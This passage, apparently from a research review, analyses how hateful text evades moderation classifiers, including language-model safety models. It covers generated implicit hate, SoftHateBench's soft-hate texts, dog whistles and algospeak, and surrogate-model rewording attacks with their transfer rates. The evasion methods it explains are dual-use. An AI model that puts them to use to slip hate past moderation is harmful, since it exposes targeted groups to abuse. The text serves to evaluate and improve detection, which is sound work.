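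Part of the problem was a lack of suitable training examples. Wen and colleagues trained a new classifier on BAD's data plus about 4,000 machine-written toxic replies. It caught 79 percent of the final model's toxic replies, while BAD caught 10 percent. A version trained without any replies from that model still caught 72 percent. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the extra examples came from GPT-3.5, whose replies LLaMA-13B had first learned to imitate.

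### Messages graded by the classifier they fooled

In *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully*, Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata (2023) showed GPT-3 examples of implicit hate against one group and steered it towards messages that a classifier would fail to recognise as hateful. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. They used a copy fine-tuned on ISHate, a dataset with labels for implicit hate from *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (2023).

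ISHate's original annotators then read the 140 new messages from each run. In the run that Ocampo and colleagues considered the best balanced, the annotators judged 70.3 percent of the messages to be implicitly hateful, and 90.7 percent of these misled HateBERT. The annotators' agreement on implicit hate in the original ISHate collection was 0.793, measured by kappa, but this figure does not cover the generated messages.

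Chai and colleagues cite the 90.7 percent as an attack success rate, but their own definition counts only texts that the classifier had first caught. The number may also overstate how many messages a platform would let through. HateBERT labeled each message as non-hate, explicit hate or implicit hate, and Ocampo and colleagues appear to count any label except implicit hate as a success, including explicit hate.

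HateBERT was also weak at detecting implicit hate. Only 866 of its roughly 20,400 training messages were implicitly hateful, and it correctly labeled just 56 percent of the ordinary implicit messages in ISHate's test set. Even without steering, it misclassified 80.2 percent of GPT-3's implicit messages. Steering raised that share by about ten percentage points.

Ocampo and colleagues graded the messages as easy, medium or hard by the probability HateBERT gave to the label "implicit hate", with a low probability making a message hard. In the run with the 90.7 percent rate, 89.7 percent of the implicit messages were hard, 2.1 percent medium and 8.3 percent easy. These grades measure difficulty for one classifier, and a human reader might find a "hard" message obvious.

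The hard messages also served as training data. After one round of retraining, HateBERT's recall on implicit hate rose from 0.56 to 0.82, but its precision, the share of its "implicit hate" labels that were correct, fell from 0.50 to 0.43. After three rounds, recall was still 0.82 and precision had fallen to 0.36.

### SoftHateBench

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It covers what the paper calls *soft hate speech*, arguments that sound reasonable but lead the reader to blame or exclude a group. The paper classifies irony, euphemism and coded language as "hard" hate speech, along with slurs and threats, so the benchmark covers only part of what other researchers call implicit hate.

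Su and colleagues base their texts on a theory of argument that separates what the author writes from what the reader infers. If a text says "HARM ruins a town" and "GROUP bring HARM", the reader infers that GROUP ruin the town, applies the familiar rule that people should remove whatever does damage, and concludes that GROUP should leave. The text's second statement accuses GROUP but contains no insult, threat or demand.

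Su and colleagues started with 265,959 posts from six public collections. They kept the posts labelled hate, removed duplicates and very short posts, and then kept only those that a large majority of eleven classifiers flagged, which left 16,426. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, extracted the hostile conclusion and the target from each post, then worked backwards from the conclusion to an argument for it. The researchers ranked the arguments and had trained annotators check them, ending with 4,745 texts about 28 groups.

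Each text has three versions, each subtler than the last. The base version names the group, the second refers to it only vaguely, and the third is a social media post that leaves the group unnamed and presents the argument with disclaimers and hints. Su and colleagues compared how twelve systems classified these versions and the original posts. The systems were three fine-tuned models of the BERT type, six general language models instructed to moderate, and three "safety models" (language models trained for moderation). The table gives the percentage of texts that each system labelled as hate.

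| System | Type | Original posts | Base version | Group vague | Hostility vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | fine-tuned | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | fine-tuned | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HateRoBERTa | fine-tuned | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | general | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT5-mini | general | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | general | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
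| Gemma3-4B | general | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | general | 94.8 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | general | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | safety | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | safety | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | safety | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Average | | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

All twelve systems detected a smaller share of the base versions and of the third-level versions than of the original posts. DeepSeek-V3.1 recognised only about a third of the base versions as hateful, although it had written them. Qwen3Guard-4B was the exception, with its detection rate rising from 27.7 to 70.8 percent when a vague reference replaced the group's name. Su and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to coded references, but they had no harmless texts for comparison, so the model may have been flagging vague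 references to any group.

The averages combine misses on the original posts with misses on later versions. But Gemma3-4B caught 97.4 percent of the originals, so one can calculate its attack success rate within narrow limits. Between 25 and 27 percent of the posts it had caught got past it in their base versions, and between 57 and 60 percent got past it in their third-level versions.

The way Su and colleagues selected the texts made the falls from 76.8 percent larger than they would be for randomly chosen hate speech and unfiltered arguments. Several of the eleven classifiers used to choose the original posts were also among the twelve under test, which raises the scores in the first column. During generation, two other classifiers filtered out arguments they classified as hate. Su and colleagues kept these two out of the final test, but classifiers often learn similar cues, so the filter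 probably made the soft texts harder for the twelve tested classifiers to detect.

Su and colleagues also gave three of the general models the unstated premise along with the text. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the third level rose from 23.0 to 92.4 percent. They conclude that the models fail because they don't infer the premise, not because they can't recognise hostility. The result fits this conclusion, but the test is weak because the premise states the hostility openly. A model would probably also flag a harmless text if someone attached "GROUP ruin the town" to it.

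### When "non-hate" may be a defensible reading

If readers disagree about whether a text is hateful, a non-hate label may be a reasonable interpretation rather than an error. Most of HateBench's successful paraphrases no longer expressed hatred or no longer had a target. This argument is stronger for implied hostility, because annotators have no slur to cite.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), which discusses how to evaluate models on subjective tasks, describes three sources of disagreement: unclear instructions, text that is ambiguous without its context, and differences in annotators' attitudes and experiences. Better instructions can reduce the first kind, but the second is harder for a classifier to handle. For example, a reclaimed slur may be hateful or not depending on who wrote it, and a classifier given only the text may lack the information to distinguish the two cases.

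*ParsHate*'s annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but only 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. The lower figure measures agreement on how a tweet expresses hatred, so it doesn't show that annotators disagreed that much about whether implicit tweets were hateful.

Some labels are doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a new classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts from the HateXplain dataset. Two researchers reviewed the disagreements and found 335 of the labels problematic. If the classifier was right in all 335 cases, its error rate was 14 percent instead of 31. But the researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so they could not find posts where the classifier had agreed with a wrong label, which would raise its error rate.

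*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found many doubtful labels in *Latent Hatred*, including a hate label on a tweet that apparently just linked to a news article about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin. Su and colleagues used both HateXplain and Latent Hatred among their six sources. The eleven-classifier filter probably removed many posts with doubtful labels, so it made the comparison with the original posts less fair but their labels more reliable.

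Su and colleagues also had three annotators read 500 generated cases at all three levels and judge whether a reader could infer a hostile view without relying on slurs or threats. By majority vote, 85 percent of the base versions passed, as did 76 percent of the versions that left the group vague and 64 percent of the subtlest. The annotators could identify the target in 99.8, 75.6 and 68.0 percent of the texts, respectively. Trained annotators had already approved the base versions once, so the 15 percent failure rate in the second check suggests that these judgements are unstable.

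The failed texts account for only some of the classifiers' misses. Excluding them would raise average detection to 51 percent for the base versions, 43 percent for the second level and 33 percent for the third. These figures assume that the annotators' rates hold for the whole benchmark and, in the classifiers' favour, that every text the classifiers flagged would have passed. On this evidence, the systems still missed about half to two thirds of the texts in which most annotators could find hostility.

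However, readers can infer a hostile view from a text that isn't hate speech. In one example, the original post is about setting fire to a Muslim woman's headscarf, while the base version says that institutions in secular states have banned such clothing. The base version doesn't mention violence and could appear in a news report. Su and colleagues describe soft hate as "policy-compliant" on the surface. A classifier that applies a policy against slurs, threats and open calls for exclusion may therefore be following that policy correctly when it labels such a text non-hate, even if the policy is too narrow.

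The systems had the most difficulty with texts about politics and social class. GPT5-mini detected 84.7 percent of the base versions about gay and lesbian people but only 20 percent of those about "elites", a group that many definitions of hate speech would not protect. Hostility in these areas often resembles an ordinary policy proposal. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of labelling TikTok comments, likewise describes distinguishing hostility to a group from criticism of a policy as a central difficulty for annotators.

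Testing a system only on hateful texts can't show whether it makes this distinction, so Su and colleagues also generated matching arguments with friendly conclusions, such as that the community should welcome GROUP. On a balanced sample of 500 hostile and friendly texts, the majority vote of three annotators matched the intended label 85.7 percent of the time. On a test that combined both kinds of text, GPT5-mini was right 72.6 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3 percent and GPT-OSS-20B 55.1 percent. People therefore appear to make the distinction better than the models do, although a vote of three has an advantage over a single model. Genuine criticism of a policy would also be harder to tell apart from soft hate than these friendly texts are.

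Another response to disagreement is to stop reducing it to a single label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* notes that researchers increasingly treat disagreement as information and propose training and testing classifiers on the full spread of annotators' answers. By that standard, if two out of five annotators find a text hateful, a score of 0.4 is accurate, and the text is labelled non-hate because the threshold is 0.5. The low scores in Wen and colleagues' experiment are harder to defend this way. If their three annotators decided by majority, at least two of them found each counted reply toxic, yet the classifiers' average confidence was below 0.2.

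## Coded words and the need to be understood

A coded term has an ordinary meaning that everyone knows and a second that only some readers know. Suppose CODE is an everyday word that some users use as a name for GROUP. To them, "CODE caused HARM" is an accusation against GROUP. Other readers see a strange remark about whatever CODE normally refers to.

A misspelling rarely appears in the training data, but CODE is a familiar word that appears there mostly in its ordinary sense. If only 20 of 1,000 training texts containing CODE are hateful, the classifier gives the word little or no weight as evidence of hate. A moderator could flag every text that contains CODE, but at those rates there would be 49 false positives for each hateful text caught.

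In the toy classifier, replacing GROUP with a CODE that has no weight has the same effect as misspelling GROUP. At a threshold of 0.5, "CODE are INSULT" still gets the hate label because of INSULT. A coded name changes the label only when the rest of the sentence contains little evidence of hate.

Readers who have never seen a code word can sometimes work out its meaning from earlier messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the gaming platform who sent a shortened substitute after the filter partly blocked their insults. Their earlier messages made its meaning clear. All the code words in that study stood for expletives, not hate speech, but any code that depends on earlier messages is a problem for a classifier that scores each message separately.

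Readers have to be taught what other coded terms mean. According to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Kopstein study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025), members of two Reddit communities used overtly antisemitic language alongside coded terms, sometimes in the same sentence. Dana Weinberg, the study's lead author, says these pairings give insiders "a roadmap or dictionary" for later posts that use the coded term alone. A classifier could learn from the same pairings if its training data included them, but it would still have to distinguish the coded sense from the ordinary one.

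### Dog whistles, euphemisms and algospeak

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, define a *dog whistle* as an expression that conveys one meaning to a broad audience and another, often hateful, to a narrow in-group. The ordinary meaning helps the speaker deny the other one and avoid moderation. Their glossary contains 340 English dog whistles, mostly from the United States. They classify 135 of these as stand-ins for a target group, and these are the most relevant to evasion because they can replace GROUP in a sentence. Others refer to policies or values, or signal that the speaker belongs to a particular group. Dog whistles need not be hateful. For example, speakers use one phrase to show Evangelical Christians that they are Evangelical too.

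*Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) distinguishes codes that insiders consciously understand from dog whistles that influence listeners without their awareness. Annotators could easily miss the second kind, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn to miss it too.

A *euphemism* replaces an offensive or unpleasant expression with a milder one, as Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) explain in *Making FETCH! Happen*. Its meaning doesn't have to be secret. For example, almost everyone knows what "passed away" means, and people who say it want to be understood.

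*Algospeak* is wording people adopt to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) contrasts it with classical cryptography, which hides messages from human eavesdroppers. Algospeak is meant to hide its meaning from moderation software while remaining clear to as many people as possible.

Many people who use algospeak have no hateful aim. Someone may write "unalive" to talk about suicide without having the post removed. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that people also use coded language to avoid censorship under authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups may use it for safety. A rule against all coded language would silence some of the people hate speech rules are supposed to protect.

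One term can belong to several of these categories. *Coded Hate*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), describes antisemites who replace the name of the group they attack with a similar-sounding everyday word, or with a picture of the object that word names. This substitution is algospeak because they use it to evade moderation, and it also works as a dog whistle if outsiders take the word literally.

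Researchers can count only the coded terms they recognise, so it is hard to know how common these terms are. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in the text of at least 11 percent of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. The videos covered many kinds of harm, including self-destructive and illegal acts, so the figure isn't specific to hate speech.

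### Dog whistles and slurs in Perspective

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how dog whistles affect Perspective's scores. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled the slot for a group's name with a standard name, slur or dog whistle for Black, Jewish or transgender people. This gave 7,665 sentences, which Perspective scored for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack.

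Sentences with standard names had the highest average toxicity score, followed by those with slurs and then those with dog whistles. Sentences with dog whistles also had the lowest average scores for severe toxicity and identity attack, and they scored lowest for each of the three groups.

"SLUR are INSULT" scores lower than "GROUP are INSULT", even though the slur adds contempt to an already hateful sentence. A classifier that relies on learned cues could produce this result, because the standard name of a group is common in training data and often appears in toxic comments, while many slurs are rare. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognise some slurs as referring to identity groups. The best-known slur against Black people was an exception, as sentences containing it almost always scored higher than the same sentences with the standard name.

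The published list contains only two slurs for each group, so a single slur can change a group's average a lot. The finding is good evidence that Perspective failed to recognise certain slurs as offensive, but weaker evidence about how it handles slurs in general.

Mendelsohn and colleagues write that dog whistles "readily evade" Perspective, but they compare average scores, not labels at a threshold, so their results don't show how many sentences evaded detection. Many of the templates contain open insults or threats, which could keep a sentence above the threshold even with a coded name in it.

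Real dog whistles tend to appear in subtler sentences than these templates. An openly violent template probably makes the text easier to flag than a natural example, but it can also leave the target unclear. If CODE usually means a type of criminal or a member of a rich elite, "CODE are INSULT" may be an attack on criminals or the rich. A low identity-attack score would then fit the literal meaning, which may be how most readers understand the sentence.

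Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could identify the covert meanings. They gave it 480 forms of the glossary's terms, each in 12 differently worded prompts, and checked the 5,760 answers by hand. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5 percent of answers when the prompt neither defined dog whistles nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3 percent when it did both. It gave the right meaning at least once for 80.3 percent of the dog whistles. GPT-3 could therefore identify most of the covert meanings, but it seldom did so without a hint, which posts on a platform don't provide.

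GPT-3 answered correctly 56.0 percent of the time for dog whistles from formal or offline settings, such as political speeches, but only 29.4 percent of the time for informal online ones. In a trial with five real texts, GPT-4 correctly identified both the term and its meaning in only two. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may identify more of the glossary's terms, especially because Mendelsohn and colleagues published it.

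### The trade-off between disguise and comprehension

A hateful post is of little use to its author if nobody understands it. Fillies and colleagues build a model around this need to be understood, using the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between addressees, whom a speaker wants to reach, and bystanders, who overhear. In algospeak, the readers are the addressees and the classifier is the bystander.

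Let $d$ be the amount of disguise, for example the number of altered words, and $U(d)$ the share of readers who still understand the message. Fillies and colleagues propose that $U$ falls along an S-shaped curve,

$$U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply understanding drops and $\beta$ is the amount of disguise at which half the readers understand. They call the point where the majority stops understanding the *Majority Understandable Modulation*, or MUM. Beyond it, more disguise still helps a text evade the classifier, but most recipients can no longer follow. If $D(d)$ is the probability that the classifier flags the text, the author's best choice of $d$ maximises

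$$U(d)\,\bigl(1-D(d)\bigr),$$

the share of readers who understand the text multiplied by its chance of getting through.

The position of the MUM depends on what readers already know. In a small forum where everyone uses CODE as a name for GROUP, using the code barely reduces understanding, so $\beta$ is high. On a large platform where 5 percent of readers know the code and nothing else in the post explains it, only about 5 percent will understand the post.

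To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, all of which GPT-4o classified as false. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its decision. A researcher then altered those words, most important first, at five levels covering roughly 10 to 50 percent of the sentence. The researcher used seven strategies, including altered spelling, emoji, paraphrase and code words, and produced 700 texts.

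Seven language models did two tasks. In the detection task, they judged whether each text contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, they tried to restore each altered word, and an answer counted as correct only if it was more than 95 percent similar to the original. The table gives the estimated number of code words at which each model's success rate fell to half.

| Model | Detection | Comprehension |
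|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Code words reduced detection faster than any other strategy for every model. Altered spellings that produced non-words had little effect. According to the fitted curves, six of the seven models still detected more than half of the texts at the highest level. Sound-alike spellings had a similarly small effect on five models. Disguises that leave the original word visible seem to have interfered little with detection, as with the recent classifiers in the spelling tests.

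Some of the numbers may be wrong. The paper gives GPT-4o mini's detection of code words as 3.7 in one table and 2.7 in another. The comprehension estimates for Ministral and Qwen are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies, which could be a copying error. The text reports a statistically significant fall in detection for 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, but the table marks 45. None of these problems changes which of the two columns above is higher, and it is the same column for all seven models.

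The models often flagged texts they could not decode. GPT-4o mini restored only 40 percent of the words when a sentence contained a single code word, but by either estimate it missed half of the texts only when they contained more than two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's comprehension of emoji fell to 50 percent at 2.7 replaced words, while its detection stayed above 50 percent throughout the tested range.

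Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can flag "anomalous patterns" without recovering the meaning. Another explanation is that detection was the easier task. If one word out of twelve is missing from a false claim about masks, the rest may still show what the claim is, so a model, like a person, can recognise the misinformation without being able to name the missing word. The test included no harmless sentences with the same disguises, so it can't show whether the models recognised the claim or were just flagging strange text.

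Newly invented code words gained an author almost nothing in this experiment. Based on the curves fitted for GPT-4o mini, an undisguised text has about a 2 percent chance of both getting through and being understood. With one code word, the chance is still about 2 percent, because the model would flag the text about 93 percent of the time and recover the original word only about 30 percent of the time. With two, it is close to zero. But the researchers invented the substitutions for the test, so no reader could have learned them beforehand. The experiment doesn't cover people who use an established code that their readers already understand.

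How well a model interprets coded language is also a poor measure of how well people understand it. A model may misread a new emoji that a teenager understands immediately, or correctly interpret an old political code that most voters miss. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that the theory needs experiments with human readers and that nobody has yet tested it on hate speech. To understand hate speech, a reader must also identify the target, which isn't necessary for a claim about masks.

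Human judgments would be reliable here only if researchers chose the judges carefully. The still-hateful rate assumes that judges can tell whether a text is hateful, but for a coded text that depends on whether they know the code. Outsiders could agree with the classifier that a coded attack is harmless, even though its intended readers understand it. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe themselves as outsiders to nearly all the communities in their glossary, and insiders have little reason to help, since explaining a code makes it less useful.

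### How codes lose their cover

A code that spreads becomes easier for outsiders to recognise. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of a television advertisement that George Bush's presidential campaign showed in 1988 about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of violent crimes. The members of Congress who mentioned Horton that year were, on average, extremely conservative. After critics called the advertisement racist, the average quickly became more liberal, and Horton's name stopped working as a dog whistle.

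A coded term can become harder to moderate as more people learn it. JTA's *A teen's guide to the antisemitic slang flourishing on social media* (2026) reports that some antisemitic codes have entered general teenage slang, where they can describe people and things unrelated to Israel or Palestinians. As more people use a term without a hostile purpose, a classifier that learned to treat it as hateful would wrongly flag more posts.

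Banning a coded word can push its users towards one that is harder to ban. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in posts that promote eating disorders. When platforms block a disguised spelling, users invent another or adopt an ordinary word that the platforms can't block without also blocking its innocent uses. The same reasoning applies to hate speech, which the paper does not study.

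Lists of coded terms go out of date. Sasse and colleagues tested whether programs could find new dog whistles by giving them a fifth of the known ones and having them search for the rest in posts from Reddit, Gab and Twitter. One established method looks for words used in similar contexts to the known terms. Its best F-scores, which weighted precision above recall, were 5.9 percent on Reddit, 1.9 percent on Gab and 2.5 percent on Twitter. The Reddit task was artificially easy because every post contained a dog whistle.

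Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, scored between 2 and 20 points higher. It finds posts whose overall meaning resembles that of posts with known dog whistles, then extracts candidate terms from them. One version first discards every post that a hate speech or toxicity classifier labels harmless. This leaves fewer posts to search, but it also removes those in which a dog whistle has hidden the hate from the classifier. That version can find a new code only in posts that the classifier flags for some other reason, such as an open insult alongside the code.

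### Looking for the mechanism instead of the word

New codes often reuse old methods. A program that has never seen an abbreviation might still recognise that someone is using initials to hide a phrase. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort coded expressions by how writers hide the meaning and how readers recover it. Their taxonomy has 11 classes, divided into 33 finer mechanisms. The classes include respelling by sound, shortening to initials, pictures and translation. About 15 percent of the coded expressions in their data used several mechanisms at once.

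They tested the taxonomy by adding it to the instructions of three language models, which had to find coded language in 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Two annotators had labelled the posts independently, with high agreement on whether a post was coded (kappa = 0.852), and then resolved their disagreements. For comparison, the models also did the task without a taxonomy and with each of four earlier ones. A further test used 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps that other researchers had labelled. The table shows the percentage of texts each model correctly classified as coded or not coded.

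| Model | English: no taxonomy | English: best earlier taxonomy | English: new taxonomy | Chinese: no taxonomy | Chinese: best earlier taxonomy | Chinese: new taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 61.9 | 62.9 |

The new taxonomy gave the best result in every case, but its gain over no taxonomy on the English posts ranged from only 1.0 point for Claude to 5.8 for GPT-5.4. Two of the earlier taxonomies gave GPT-5.4 worse results than using none. The gains on the Chinese reviews were larger, between 8.0 and 11.7 points, but started from lower scores. Without a taxonomy, DeepSeek did hardly better on these reviews than labelling every one "not coded", which would have been right 51 percent of the time.

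GPT-5.4 improved mainly by marking more expressions as coded. It found 48 percent of the coded expressions without a taxonomy and 62 percent with the new one, but the share of its marked expressions that were correct fell from 79 to 71 percent. Firoozfar and colleagues say this may suit an early screening step but warn against using it as an automatic moderation rule. Errors would probably be more frequent on a real platform, because the researchers deliberately collected posts likely to contain codes, and 45 percent of their sample did.

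The new taxonomy helped least where the disguise was already visible. With it, GPT-5.4 detected 94 percent of posts with altered spelling, up from 92 percent with the best earlier taxonomy. It detected 95 percent of posts that used ciphers and similar systems, up from 59 percent without a taxonomy. Of the 11 classes, the hardest to detect with the new taxonomy was posts in which an existing word or sign had taken on a new meaning, the class closest to dog whistles. GPT-5.4 detected 71 percent of these, up from 56 percent without a taxonomy. The comparison may favour the new taxonomy because the classes come from it.

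The annotators labelled whether a post was coded, not whether it was hateful, so the improvement doesn't show that hate speech detection got better. A coded attack on GROUP and a coded request for help with suicidal thoughts can use the same mechanism. Firoozfar and colleagues propose having a separate model or a human reviewer judge intent, target and harm, but they have not yet tested this.

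## Why a rewording that misleads one classifier may fail on another

Each classifier has its own decision boundary, so a rewording that crosses one boundary may stay on the hate side of another. *Transfer* occurs when a text that misleads one classifier also misleads a second. How often this happens depends on how much the two boundaries differ, and hate speech classifiers can disagree widely even about unmodified texts.

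### Collections that label different things as hate

Gröndahl and colleagues tested six of their two-label classifiers, each on the dataset it was trained on and on three others. The table gives F1 averaged over the hate and non-hate labels, with scores on each classifier's own dataset in bold.

| Classifier and training data | Wikipedia comments | Davidson tweets | Racist and sexist tweets | Tweets on refugees and Muslims |
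|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character counts, logistic, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Character counts, neural, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Word network, Davidson tweets | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Word network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
| Word network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |
| Word LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.23 | 0.33 | **0.78** | 0.47 |

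The classifiers scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on their own collections and between 0.11 and 0.51 on the others. A program that labelled every text non-hate would score between 0.41 and 0.49, assuming the test sets contain the same share of hate as the full collections. Only 6 of the classifiers' 18 scores on the other collections were higher than that program's. The three word networks scored so low on the Wikipedia comments that they must have labelled more than 80 percent of the harmless ones as hate. The comments average 84 words and the tweets about 20, and this difference in length may have contributed to the low scores.

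The labels also mean different things in different collections. Annotators of the Wikipedia comments looked for personal attacks, while another collection separates racist and sexist tweets from the rest. A sweeping claim about GROUP that addresses nobody in particular could therefore count as hate in the tweets but not in the Wikipedia comments. The design of the model explains little of the fall in scores. Gröndahl and colleagues' four retrained models scored almost the same on the Wikipedia comments and within 0.07 of each other on every other collection.

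Newer classifiers have the same problem. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026), a classifier scored 0.795 on its own English collection and 0.431 on another English collection. When the language changed too, the score fell by only a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. The paper attributes most of the loss to annotation standards, since the classifier's own collection emphasises swearing and direct insults while the other includes much indirect discrimination. However, the other collection's compilers found posts by searching for identity keywords, so its topics and vocabulary probably differ too.

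*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that relabelling two test collections improved the results in every experiment, which is better evidence that labels matter.

Broader training data can reduce the gap. Shen and colleagues found that two classifiers, TweetHate and LFTW, generally handled unfamiliar collections better. TweetHate was trained on 13 collections of tweets, and LFTW's training data includes texts that people altered to challenge the model. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports fairly stable scores on four collections for classifiers trained on its machine-written texts, though its developers ran this evaluation themselves.

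Large language models that classify from instructions also often give the same content markedly different labels, according to several studies cited in *xList-Hate* (2026). *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that these differences cluster around particular identity groups.

Some rewordings appear to mislead a second classifier only because it would have labelled the original text non-hate anyway. A fair test of transfer therefore includes only texts that both classifiers labelled as hate before the rewording.

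### Shared and private weaknesses

Two classifiers can give the same label to almost everything people normally write and still label a rewording differently. Suppose a second toy classifier has the same weights as the original, except that RARE has a weight of +1.8 instead of +0.1 because the second classifier's training data contained many hateful uses of the word. If one ordinary text in fifty contains RARE, the two classifiers give the same label to at least 98 percent of ordinary texts. But "GROUP are RARE" scores 0.475 on the original classifier and 0.83 on the second, so at a threshold of 0.5 the rewording evades only the original.

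Padding a sentence with friendly words does transfer between the two classifiers. "GROUP are INSULT FRIENDLY FRIENDLY" scores 0.40 on both because both give FRIENDLY the same negative weight. A rewording is more likely to transfer if it exploits a weakness that the classifiers share, and classifiers trained on similar labels probably share many weaknesses.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied how the transfer of attacks between models depends on a model's design and size, how it splits text into pieces, and how it represents words as numbers. They also looked for a group of models that could produce texts that fool almost all existing models, and attributed such texts to flaws in the learning process and bias in the training data. Most attacks transfer less successfully than that. The survey *Adversarial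 Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that attacks on text models still lost much of their effect on a model or dataset other than the original.

### What "stealthy" means in HateBench

Shen and colleagues used surrogate models that imitated Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate to test whether rewordings that misled a surrogate also misled its target. They call this scenario a "stealthy hate campaign" because the target received only one request per finished text, while TextFooler searched for rewordings on the surrogate.

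Against Perspective, the "stealthy" rewordings developed on the RoBERTa surrogate were, if anything, cruder than those developed directly. They changed more of the words (18.9 percent instead of 11.9 percent), and they had lower average similarity to the originals (0.80 instead of 0.87) and higher perplexity (179 instead of 109).

| Surrogate | Target | Agreement on ordinary texts | Success on surrogate | Success on target |
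|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Perspective | 0.955 | 0.992 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | OpenAI | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.327 |
| RoBERTa | TweetHate | 0.955 | 0.966 | 0.496 |
| BERT | Perspective | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.378 |
| BERT | OpenAI | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.254 |
| BERT | TweetHate | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.208 |

The surrogates gave the same label as their targets to 93 to 96 percent of ordinary texts. Nearly every rewording got past the surrogate, but at most half then got past the target, whereas direct search had succeeded about 97 percent of the time.

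The share of rewordings that fooled the classifier and were still hateful was probably lower still. Shen and colleagues had people check the rewordings developed directly against the target classifier, but they report no such check for those developed on surrogates. If 73.3 percent of the surrogate rewordings were still hateful, as with TextFooler's direct rewordings against Perspective, the share would fall from 0.471 to about 0.35. It could be smaller, since the surrogate rewordings changed more words.

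One target, TweetHate, is a RoBERTa model like one of the surrogates, although Shen and colleagues describe the surrogates as different in design from the targets. This shared design may explain why the choice of surrogate mattered most for TweetHate, where the RoBERTa surrogate beat the BERT surrogate by 29 percentage points, compared with 9 for Perspective and 7 for OpenAI's endpoint.

Giving TextFooler white-box access to the surrogate's gradients helped very little, raising success on the targets by 0.2 to 4.5 points. Gradients describe the surrogate precisely, but they can't show where it differs from the target.

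With about 119 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.471 rate runs from 0.38 to 0.56. The rates may also vary considerably between runs, because a sample log that Shen and colleagues published with their code has a success rate of 0.588 on the target, higher than any in the paper.

### How 95 percent agreement can become 47

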